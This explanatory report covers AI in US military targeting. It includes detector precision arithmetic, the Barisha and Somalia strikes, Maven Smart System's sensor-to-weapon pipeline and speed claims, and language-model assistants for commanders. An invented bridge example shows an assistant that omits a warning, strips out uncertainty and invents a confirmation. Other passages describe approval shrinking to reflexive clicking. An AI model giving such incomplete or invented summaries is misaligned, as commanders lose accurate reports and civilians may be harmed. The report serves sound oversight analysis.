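Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross an area and 20 of them are military. A detector finds 90% of the military vehicles, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 civilian ones, which is 49. The analyst gets 67 alerts, of which 18 are correct, so the detector's precision is 27% even though its recall is 90%.

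Accuracy, the share of vehicles classified correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when the vehicles sought are rare. This detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A program that never flags anything would classify 980 correctly.

Now suppose a stricter threshold cuts the recall to 70% and the rate of wrongly flagged civilian vehicles to 1%.

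| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 18 | 14 |
| Military vehicles missed | 2 | 6 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 49 | about 10 |
| Precision | 27% | 58% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |

The stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more targets, and it leaves the analyst fewer alerts to check. At a minute each, the original threshold's 67 alerts take more than an hour, and the stricter threshold's 24 take less than half an hour. Under the original threshold, an analyst who correctly dismisses four out of five false alerts will still pass along about ten civilian vehicles as military. That may be acceptable if another drone will take a closer look, but not if the next step is a strike.

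The same detector's precision also depends on how common military vehicles are in the area. Near a front line, 200 of the 1,000 vehicles might be military. With the original threshold, the detector would correctly flag 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 civilian ones, for a precision of 82%. An officer who learned to trust its flags there would trust them far too much after a transfer to a town where military vehicles are rare.

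### Ten frames of the same truck

An analyst may feel more confident if the software has flagged a pickup as military in ten frames instead of one. That would make sense if the errors in different frames were independent. With a 5% chance of a false flag in each frame, a civilian vehicle would then be flagged three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries.

Ten matching labels in a row are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A drone films perhaps 30 frames a second, so ten frames cover a third of a second, during which the truck, the light, the camera angle and the pipes barely change. If the pipes look like a gun in the first frame, they will still look like one in the tenth. Suppose that in the earlier example, 40 of the 49 false alerts come from something lasting about the vehicle, such as its shape or load, and nine come from passing glare or blur. Requiring ten matching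 frames is worthwhile because it will remove the nine, but it will leave the 40.

The opposite rule, an alert as soon as any frame passes the threshold, makes false alerts more likely. If each frame independently had only a 0.1% chance of a false flag, a civilian vehicle filmed for 1,000 frames, or about 33 seconds, would have a 63% chance of setting off an alert. Tests on single photographs can't reveal this, so buyers need to test the whole process on video, including the tracker and the alert rule.

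A useful cross-check would be a side view of the truck, radar from a second aircraft, or word from someone on the ground who knows whose truck it is.

### Why detectors miss and mislabel vehicles

Researchers mostly report average precision (AP), which is 100% for a perfect detector. They sort the detections by score and average the precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of vehicles found). An AP of 27% therefore does not mean that the detector found 27% of the vehicles. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The most common rule, AP50, requires the area the two boxes share to be at least half of the area they cover together. A stricter version averages the results for overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

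Small objects are a major weakness of public detectors. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of them on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. Only members of the research consortium had access to the footage, so no public model could have trained on it. On the stricter measure, no model reached 10% for small objects (fewer than 32 by 32 pixels) filmed from the air. The best result for large objects was 58.9% across air and ground views. Extra training on VisDrone raised one of the best models from 17.5% to 27.1% AP50 on aerial footage, but lowered its score on ground footage from 26.9% to 18.9%.

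These scores are a poor guide to the systems armies use, because those can train on military video. The stricter overlap rule also penalised harmless differences, such as boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from one French site, so nobody can separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the place. But the test was also too easy in one respect, because the researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into one class. A detector got full credit for finding a vehicle without having to tell an army truck from a van. The researchers conclude that training on military footage is still essential, which seems right.

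Detectors also tend to do worse in a new region, where the roads, buildings, light and mix of cars are different. Fang and colleagues trained four car detectors on aerial images from New Zealand or from a public collection called DOTA, then tested them in Utah, where their AP50 scores ranged from 50% to 71%. They then trained the detectors on artificial pictures of Utah, made by an image generator, with the positions of the cars marked. This raised the scores by 4 to 23 percentage points, to between 67% and 76%, so the unfamiliar setting probably explains a good part of the original shortfall. The real Utah images needed only a yes-or-no label for whether a car was present, which is much less work than drawing boxes. But the method still requires images of the new place, and an army that arrives there in a hurry may have few.

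The Utah work also showed how hard it is to choose a threshold in advance. When the researchers labelled images with fixed thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, low thresholds let in more false cars and high ones left out real cars. No threshold was consistently best across the datasets. Switching to a different model may not solve the problem either. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva and Remer, 2026) compared four designs on surveillance images and found that a new setting affected the results more than the choice of design. Its tasks were different, such as telling the front of a vehicle from the rear, so it is only indirect evidence about military drones.

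Fog can ruin detection sooner than a test in only "good" and "bad" weather would suggest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test with ten levels of artificial fog. The detector's average precision fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and much of the drop came with light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images helped at every fog level, but it reduced performance in clear air by 9.1% and did not prevent the collapse in extreme fog. The test used drones seen from below, so the exact figures don't carry over to trucks seen from above, but fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background in both cases.

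At night, infrared cameras can replace ordinary ones, but their images differ enough to need their own training data. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points to large differences even among infrared datasets, which vary in location, altitude, weather and sensor. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used drone images of military scenes to simulate poor visibility, thermal images and darkness. Simulation is an easy way to find out whether a detector fails, but it is weaker evidence that the detector works, since a real engine that has been off for six hours may give a different heat pattern from the simulated one.

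Rare classes make a model harder to train and to test. If only 50 of 100,000 training images show a certain missile launcher, a model can mislabel all of them and still have a low average error. If the test set has ten launchers, one miss changes the measured recall by ten percentage points. Developers can add artificial images or repeat the rare ones, but 50 photographs of a launcher in one desert still give a model little information about how it looks in a forest.

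An enemy will also try to make detection fail. Camouflage nets, branches and mud break up a vehicle's outline and mostly reduce recall, while decoys mostly reduce precision. If the enemy adds 30 inflatable tanks to the 1,000 vehicles in the earlier example and the detector flags 90% of the decoys, the analyst gets 27 more false alerts and precision falls from 27% to 19%. The detector may still be working as trained, since inflatable tanks are made to look like the real tanks in its training images. Attacking a decoy wastes a missile and could still kill people who live nearby.

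The published figures for early Maven are hard to compare with any of these tests. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), an account of a joint analysis by the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, cites Manson's book as saying that the first models had a "detection accuracy" below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. If this means precision, even a detector with 90% recall can have a precision of 27% when targets are rare. If it means recall, the software missed most of what it was supposed to find. The figures describe the first generation of models, not today's.

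### What a vehicle's appearance does not settle

Even a system that detected military vehicles perfectly could not tell from that alone whether a vehicle was a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A camera can capture some of an object's nature and location, but the object's use and purpose are much harder to determine from a few seconds of video.

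A pickup may carry fighters to an attack or farm workers to an olive press. From above, both groups may look like men sitting in the back of the same model of truck, possibly with rifles, since civilians in some places carry them for protection. A person labelling training images can tell that the vehicle is a pickup but usually can't tell who the passengers are. If developers still create a "hostile pickup" class, its labels will have to come from what earlier analysts believed, and the model will learn their mistakes along with their correct judgements.

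A military ambulance belongs to an army and may be the same model as the troop carrier beside it, but the law protects it unless its side uses it to harm the enemy, for example by moving ammunition. A red cross one metre wide is eight pixels wide in the image if each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres, but only two if each pixel covers half a metre. On an infrared image, the painted cross may not show up.

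Suppose three of the 18 correctly flagged military vehicles in the earlier calculation are ambulances. The detector's precision for military vehicles is still 27%, but at most 15 of the 67 alerts, or 22%, are for vehicles that forces may attack. Newer, general-purpose AI models do not remove this difficulty. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that they regularly mistook ambulances and surrendering soldiers for targets in simulated scenarios.

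### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book and interviews by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that most of the surveillance equipment was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

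A passenger named Barakat told NPR that helicopters had hit the vehicle while his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. His two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim that the strike had harmed civilians. After NPR's investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

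Maven found a vehicle that people had overlooked. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a correct result, and it would raise the software's recall. The same ability had helped find a person hiding in the bushes in Somalia, but in Syria it drew the military's attention to three farm workers. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was in identifying the people in the vehicle, not in detecting it.

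The published accounts omit most of what one would need to judge the commander's decision, including the class or score that Maven assigned, how long the commander had, and what else the commander knew. Since people had missed the vehicle until the alert, they may also have had little video of where it had come from. During a raid, a commander has good reason to worry about an unknown vehicle approaching the troops, but a late alert about something nobody has been following is also the kind that most needs checking. The case supports the claim that AI can bring a new vehicle into a strike decision. It does not show that AI misidentified the vehicle or that the commander relied on a label from Maven.

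### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia go back to 2007. For the analysis published in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version on Airwars's site, dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, to December 2017, a date taken from Manson's reporting.

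In the two years before, according to Bot Mutiny, Airwars counted 64 alleged strikes, at least 25 civilian deaths and eight civilian injuries. In the two years after, it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 recorded deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, about 0.52. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The rise in the number of strikes is far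 too large to dismiss as chance.

Maven could have contributed to that rise. It was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, and if each strike carries some risk to civilians, more strikes will kill more of them even when the software is accurate. But any of three other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, without any AI. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The designation loosened earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

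The timing makes the causes even harder to separate. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Operators in Somalia also disconnected Maven's software at first because they found it useless, so Maven may not have been in use for part of the "after" period. A month-by-month comparison would help a little. To measure Maven's effect properly, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses the information needed for this, and according to the analysis itself, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible.

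The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars took over older records and added thousands of sources, mostly local Somali media and social media. Reporters may miss deaths in areas that al-Shabaab controls, and armed groups may describe dead fighters as civilians. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported Airwars's estimate of 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007. The newer minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars must have revised its records or its way of counting. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had admitted only two deaths by 2020, a figure so far below 71 that it can hardly serve as a check.

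None of this supports the claim that Maven made strikes safer, either. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm or improved accuracy. Palantir, in reply to questions, called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply includes no figures to support this. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. If so, it was a convenient place to try out unfinished software, but it would have been hard to learn afterwards what the software had done.

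### The Kabul drone strike

People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing an attack for Islamic State. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers the analysts took for explosives most likely held water. The military first defended the strike and admitted the mistake about three weeks later. The Air Force inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, meaning that the analysts had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed.

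Eight hours of video did not save them, because each new stop looked suspicious in light of the earlier ones. Ten frames of a pickup are weak evidence for much the same reason: the observations are not independent. Checking with an independent source, such as the aid organisation, could have helped more than another hour of watching.

Maven played no part in the strike, as Kraus notes, but one member of its team later argued on LinkedIn that the ten people killed would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone video. A vehicle detector probably would not have saved them, because it would have labelled the Toyota a car, which everyone already knew. The argument is stronger for software that detects people. According to the inspector general, a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. Software that marked the child might have led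 to the strike being called off, if the alert had reached someone who had the authority to do so and was still willing to doubt the target.

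## How Maven Smart System turns detections into strike options

Project Maven's first software drew boxes around objects it detected in drone video. To get someone to act on a detection, an analyst had to transfer the information to other systems, such as one for maps and another for available weapons. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the detections, maps and weapons information on one screen. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do the same work.

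Much of the platform took shape at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, its soldiers looked for targets, submitted them for approval and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and company engineers working beside them noted what to fix. At least 21 companies took part. Some soldiers were unimpressed at first, and one said that AI for artillery didn't work.

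### From a data feed to a strike

To detect a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, the platform first needs data that might show it. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Many sensors use their own data formats, so ordinary software has to convert the data.

The converted data go into a shared data model, a common set of rules for describing things. Such a model represents the launcher as an object with a position, a time, a source and perhaps a link to the unit that owns it. A radar return and a satellite photograph can attach to the same object. This is mostly database engineering, though a program may use machine learning to judge whether two reports concern the same launcher. Mistakes here are easy to miss. If two reports rest on the same satellite photograph, the launcher may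 appear to have two independent sources when it has only one.

A machine-learning detector finds the launcher in an image. The detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Users can also choose which detection algorithms to run.

Next, someone nominates the launcher as a target. The software opens a record and sends it to the people who have to check, prioritise and approve it. It can also limit what each user sees according to role and security clearance, and none of this requires machine learning.

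The platform then ranks the available weapons. With invented figures, the options might look like this:

| Option | Distance | Time to strike | Fuel left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 60 km | 4 minutes | Not relevant |
| Armed drone | 30 km | 6 minutes | 9 hours |
| Fighter aircraft | 120 km | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |

When the options for striking the warehouse are sorted by time, the rocket launcher comes first. But if there are night workers inside, the drone may be the better choice, because it can watch the site for a few minutes and may carry a smaller warhead. CSIS says the interface also shows information about civilian populations. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the ranking component the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. Its examples of ranking factors are suitable ordnance, flying time, weapons already loaded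 and the location of friendly forces, and do not include civilians.

Despite its name, the recommender may not use machine learning, since a program can calculate flying times from distance and speed and sort the results. It is unclear from public descriptions whether it does. The method affects how easily an officer can check the ranking, because an officer can read a written rule and object to it, while a ranking learned from past choices may repeat habits that nobody wrote down.

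An authorized person then approves the strike, and the software passes on the order. In a 2020 test the platform sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher, and by 2023 it was generating artillery missions in real operations from Qatar, according to Sandboxx. After the strike, users watch the result through the same surveillance feeds and store the damage assessment. A detector may help find the wreck of the launcher, but an analyst would need other evidence to find out who was in the warehouse.

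Detection is the only step that clearly depends on machine learning, although the platform has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, since late 2024. Much of the time saved probably comes from ordinary software that removes the need to copy and search for data. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A test of the detector alone would therefore cover only a small part of the platform, and would miss a wrongly merged record or a badly chosen default in the weapon ranking.

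### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about the platform's efficiency is Probasco's. She writes that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, the platform's chief architect, later gave the same two numbers in an interview and said he had seen them in "stats". He was more likely repeating the same claim than citing a second measurement.

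Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Those methods suit the study's subject, which was how the software came about. But the study does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the share of correct identifications. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets. It is also unclear whether the two headcounts cover the same jobs. The 20 people in the exercise cell had help from company engineers, and other people had trained the detectors.

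The platform plausibly lets far fewer people handle the same number of targets because it removes so much clerical work, but a 100-fold reduction in staff is much less certain.

Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Sandboxx presents 1,000 targets an hour as something the platform can already do, but Probasco describes it only as a goal. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

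### Tenfold, then fivefold

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster. The agency was responsible for Maven's computer-vision models, so the official was well placed to know but also had an interest in defending the programme.

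In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. This is the same factor of five, so it may well be the same estimate in another form. A tenfold gain from computer vision would put the rate before computer vision at about 100 a day, but nobody has published a measurement of that rate.

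"Processing" a target could mean detecting it, nominating it or taking it through to approval, and these steps can speed up by very different amounts. A detector may scan images a thousand times faster than a person, while the lawyer who reviews the strike still works at the same speed. Without a definition, the official's figures show little more than that insiders think the gain is large.

### One target every 86 seconds

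The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven Smart System with helping, and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Manson was more careful in her interview with Hendrix, saying the figure "doesn't have to be because of AI". The number of aircraft and missiles within range also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day, and the United States had time to assemble them.

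A rate of 1,000 strikes a day is one about every 86 seconds, but this doesn't tell us how long each target was reviewed, because many targets can be under review at once. In the same way, a car factory may finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build.

The same applies to people reviewing targets. With one reviewer spending half an hour per target, reviewing the 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. About 21 reviewers on duty at all times could finish within the day, which would take 63 people in three eight-hour shifts. Staff also do much of the work for a planned campaign weeks or months before it opens, and on the day they may only need to check that nothing has changed.

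The later pace fits this explanation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If about 1,000 of those fell on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 324 a day, or one every four and a half minutes. One would expect a force working through a prepared list to start with a burst. The count includes 1,450 industrial targets, such as factories, which planners could have studied long before the war.

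But the arithmetic does not show that the reviews were careful either. An officer who signs off a list of 200 targets in half an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. And if one commander had to approve all 1,000 on the first day, the average really would be no more than 86 seconds, even without sleep. To find out how careful the reviews were, investigators would need the platform's logs, if it keeps them, showing when staff nominated each target, who opened the record and for how long, and how many targets they rejected. The Pentagon has not published these details.

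Stanley also credited the platform with helping to strike the 13,000 targets, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). "Helping" could mean that a detector found the target, or only that a planner used the map to choose an aircraft. The White House called all the targets legitimate, but news organisations reported damage to civilian sites, including the school in Minab.

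### Whether faster work means less checking

CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can assign tasks in the interface and validate the labels that AI produces. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people always make the final decision to strike. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

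Cukor's figures support this view better than the features of the interface do. If a target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, with 97 spent collecting data and three on analysis, software that made the work ten times faster would cut the total to ten minutes. Staff could even double their analysis to six minutes, as long as collecting the data took no more than four.

The larger speed claims are harder to reconcile with people analysing each target as much as before. A fiftyfold gain would leave two minutes per target, and a cell of 20 doing the work of 2,000 would leave one. Both are less than the original three minutes of analysis, even if collecting the data now takes no time. Either people analyse each target less, or software does part of the analysis. Cukor was surely giving a rough impression and not the result of a time study, so his exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight.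 Still, the larger the claimed speedup, the less plausible it is that people check as much as they used to.

Manson's reporting suggests that people have become less careful about checking the system's output. She describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why it had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and she does not report how many of the accepted targets were wrong. He may also have been approving targets for further review rather than for strikes. But the next reviewer would then see a target that an analyst had apparently confirmed, and might therefore check it less closely.

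Probasco found two more encouraging cases. In one, soldiers switched off an algorithm when they noticed that it had become less accurate. In the other, they noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and worked with the developers to improve it. Users can evidently resist the software when its mistakes are visible. Anyone watching the video can see that a detector is missing half the vehicles in fog, but an outdated military label on a civilian building can go unnoticed because everything on the screen may look normal.

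Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". The published evidence doesn't show how often that happens. Commanders can truthfully say that a person approves every strike, even though Manson's targeter had little idea why he was clicking.

### How much of the chain can run by itself

In principle, the platform needs very few human steps, Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes in May 2026 (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). Once a person approves a target, the software can make the whole connection from the sensor that found it to the weapon that strikes it. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on.

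In one representative's example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. One person still approves the target and another releases the weapon. But the pilot may have only the data in the message to go on. If the coordinates are wrong, the pilot won't be able to tell without seeing the target or having other information about it.

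Polly Scully, Palantir's defence lead in the United Kingdom, told Janes that a human stays in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. The amount of human involvement therefore depends more on how each customer sets up the software than on what it can do. Janes also understood that some European forces had gone further than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically, but did not name them. These are a supplier's descriptions of its own product, and they do not establish what American or European forces do in an ordinary strike.

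### A permanent American programme

The Pentagon began paying for wide use of the platform in 2024. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using the platform by March 2026.

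On 9 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own place in the defence budget, so it no longer depends on experimental funds. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing" (DefenseScoop, 2026). His memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracting. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

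The number of users grew from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official who gave the last two figures, said that everybody wants the platform once they see its power. These totals do not reliably show how many people work on strikes, because Transcom's logistics tools run on the same platform.

Staff have fewer alternatives to Maven as more of them move to it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Having fewer systems reduces retyping and copying errors. But if an old system kept its own records, replacing it also removes a chance for analysts to notice when those records disagree with others.

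### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, and that no other supplier competed for it. NATO's military headquarters said Maven was already active in nine member countries.

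The NATO system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan explains in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system had met all the command's requirements and received security approval for classified networks. It supports language models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta. Three months earlier, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's joint headquarters, had told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what the software could do for it. The two accounts are compatible, because a system can meet its technical requirements before its users know when to rely on it.

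Germany and France have not adopted the platform for their own armed forces because they do not want to depend on an American supplier. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). The German and French objection concerns control of the software and data, so it is not evidence of how accurately the software identifies targets.

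### What outsiders can check about accuracy

No public, independent test shows how often Maven Smart System's proposed targets are correct, or how often users catch the wrong ones. Probasco reports that the MORSE Corporation was hired to evaluate the software continuously during development, but her study contains no accuracy results. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the programme in 2022 and praised its management of contracts, not the accuracy of its software. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. Maven Smart System is now a core part of that effort.

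Shabibi's comparison of strikes in Somalia is the closest thing to outside evidence, but it covers only Maven's early detectors. Researchers cannot simply repeat it for the current platform, because the number of American strikes that involved Maven's algorithms is still classified.

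## Language models that summarise and propose plans for commanders

Headquarters use language models mainly to condense reports, answer questions and draft courses of action. Because a commander usually reads a few sentences in place of the reports behind them, the models' mistakes are harder to see than a detector's box around the wrong vehicle, which anyone who looks at the picture might notice.

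### How a headquarters assistant works

When an officer asks whether supply trucks can cross a certain bridge, the assistant first searches the headquarters' files. In a common design, software has already split every report into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It skips any report the officer isn't cleared to read.

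The software places the chosen passages in the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on for its answer. The context has limited room, so if a search finds 400 relevant passages, the software may include only the 20 that match best. The model then drafts a summary from these passages, with references to the reports it used.

Some assistants can call other tools. If the officer asks how long a detour would take, the model can send both locations to a route-planning program and put the result in its answer. Such assistants are agents, like those that prepare problems for logistics solvers.

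### Three reports on one bridge

In this invented example, the files contain three reports on the bridge.

| Source | Time | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army engineers | Monday, 07:00 | Inspected on foot, safe for trucks up to 40 tonnes | High |
| Satellite image | Wednesday, 14:00 | Road surface appears intact, supports not visible | Moderate |
| Local resident, by telephone | Wednesday, 22:00 | Heard an explosion and saw part of a support fall into the river | Low |

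The assistant's summary reads "The bridge is passable" and cites the engineers.

The summary omits the resident's call. The model may have dropped the call because it was rated low-confidence. Or the search may have missed it, if the resident talked about "the crossing by the mill" and the report never uses the word "bridge". If the call is in a file above the officer's clearance, the assistant can't use it. An intelligence officer with the right clearance could at least advise waiting.

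The summary also omits the uncertainty in the reports, changing "appears intact, supports not visible" to "is passable". Its present tense makes the engineers' finding sound current, although they inspected the bridge 73 hours before the officer asked and two and a half days before the reported explosion.

Now suppose the summary continues, "Engineers confirmed this on Wednesday night." No report contains this, so the model has invented it. The officer has some chance of catching the invention because the false claim is on the screen. Opening the reference would expose it, and an officer who knew that the engineers had left the area by Tuesday might notice it without checking.

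The officer would see nothing to question in the other three errors. The engineers did find the bridge safe, so anyone who opens the reference will find support for the summary. To discover the problem, the officer would have to look for another report, and the summary gives no reason to do so. In testing, an evaluator who checks only whether a source supports each sentence would also miss the problem and give "The bridge is passable" full marks.

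### Language models in Maven Smart System

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe several tools in this layer. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. The documents do not show how often headquarters rely on these tools.

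Much of the public's impression of AI planning comes from demonstrations. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, gets several courses of action and proceeds with parts of one in the same window. The scenario was invented, and the video showed capabilities that Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company described an agent that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. This example is closer to a working product, but it also comes from the supplier.

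Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He gave no figures for how often their interpretations were right.

News organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and through an unspecified Palantir system when they captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to pick targets and plan bombing missions. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which relies partly on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, argues that Claude is an add-on that links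 Maven's other parts and makes them easier to operate, and that it does not directly recommend targets.

Defense One makes a good case that Maven does not need Claude, since its data fusion and damage assessment predate any language model in it. But this doesn't settle how much Claude mattered when staff did use it. A model that only connects other programs still has to interpret the officer's request, choose which program to run and put the results into words. The resident's call in the bridge example was lost in those steps.

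A Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that month-to-month use of Maven as a whole grew during the war by 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. These figures measure demand, which may grow because summaries are convenient, even if no one checks what they leave out.

The Pentagon moved to drop Claude in 2026 after a contract dispute with Anthropic, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Changing the model is also a safety matter, because a different model may treat the same three bridge reports differently. Tests of the old assistant are weak evidence of how the new one will behave, so they need to be repeated on the new model.

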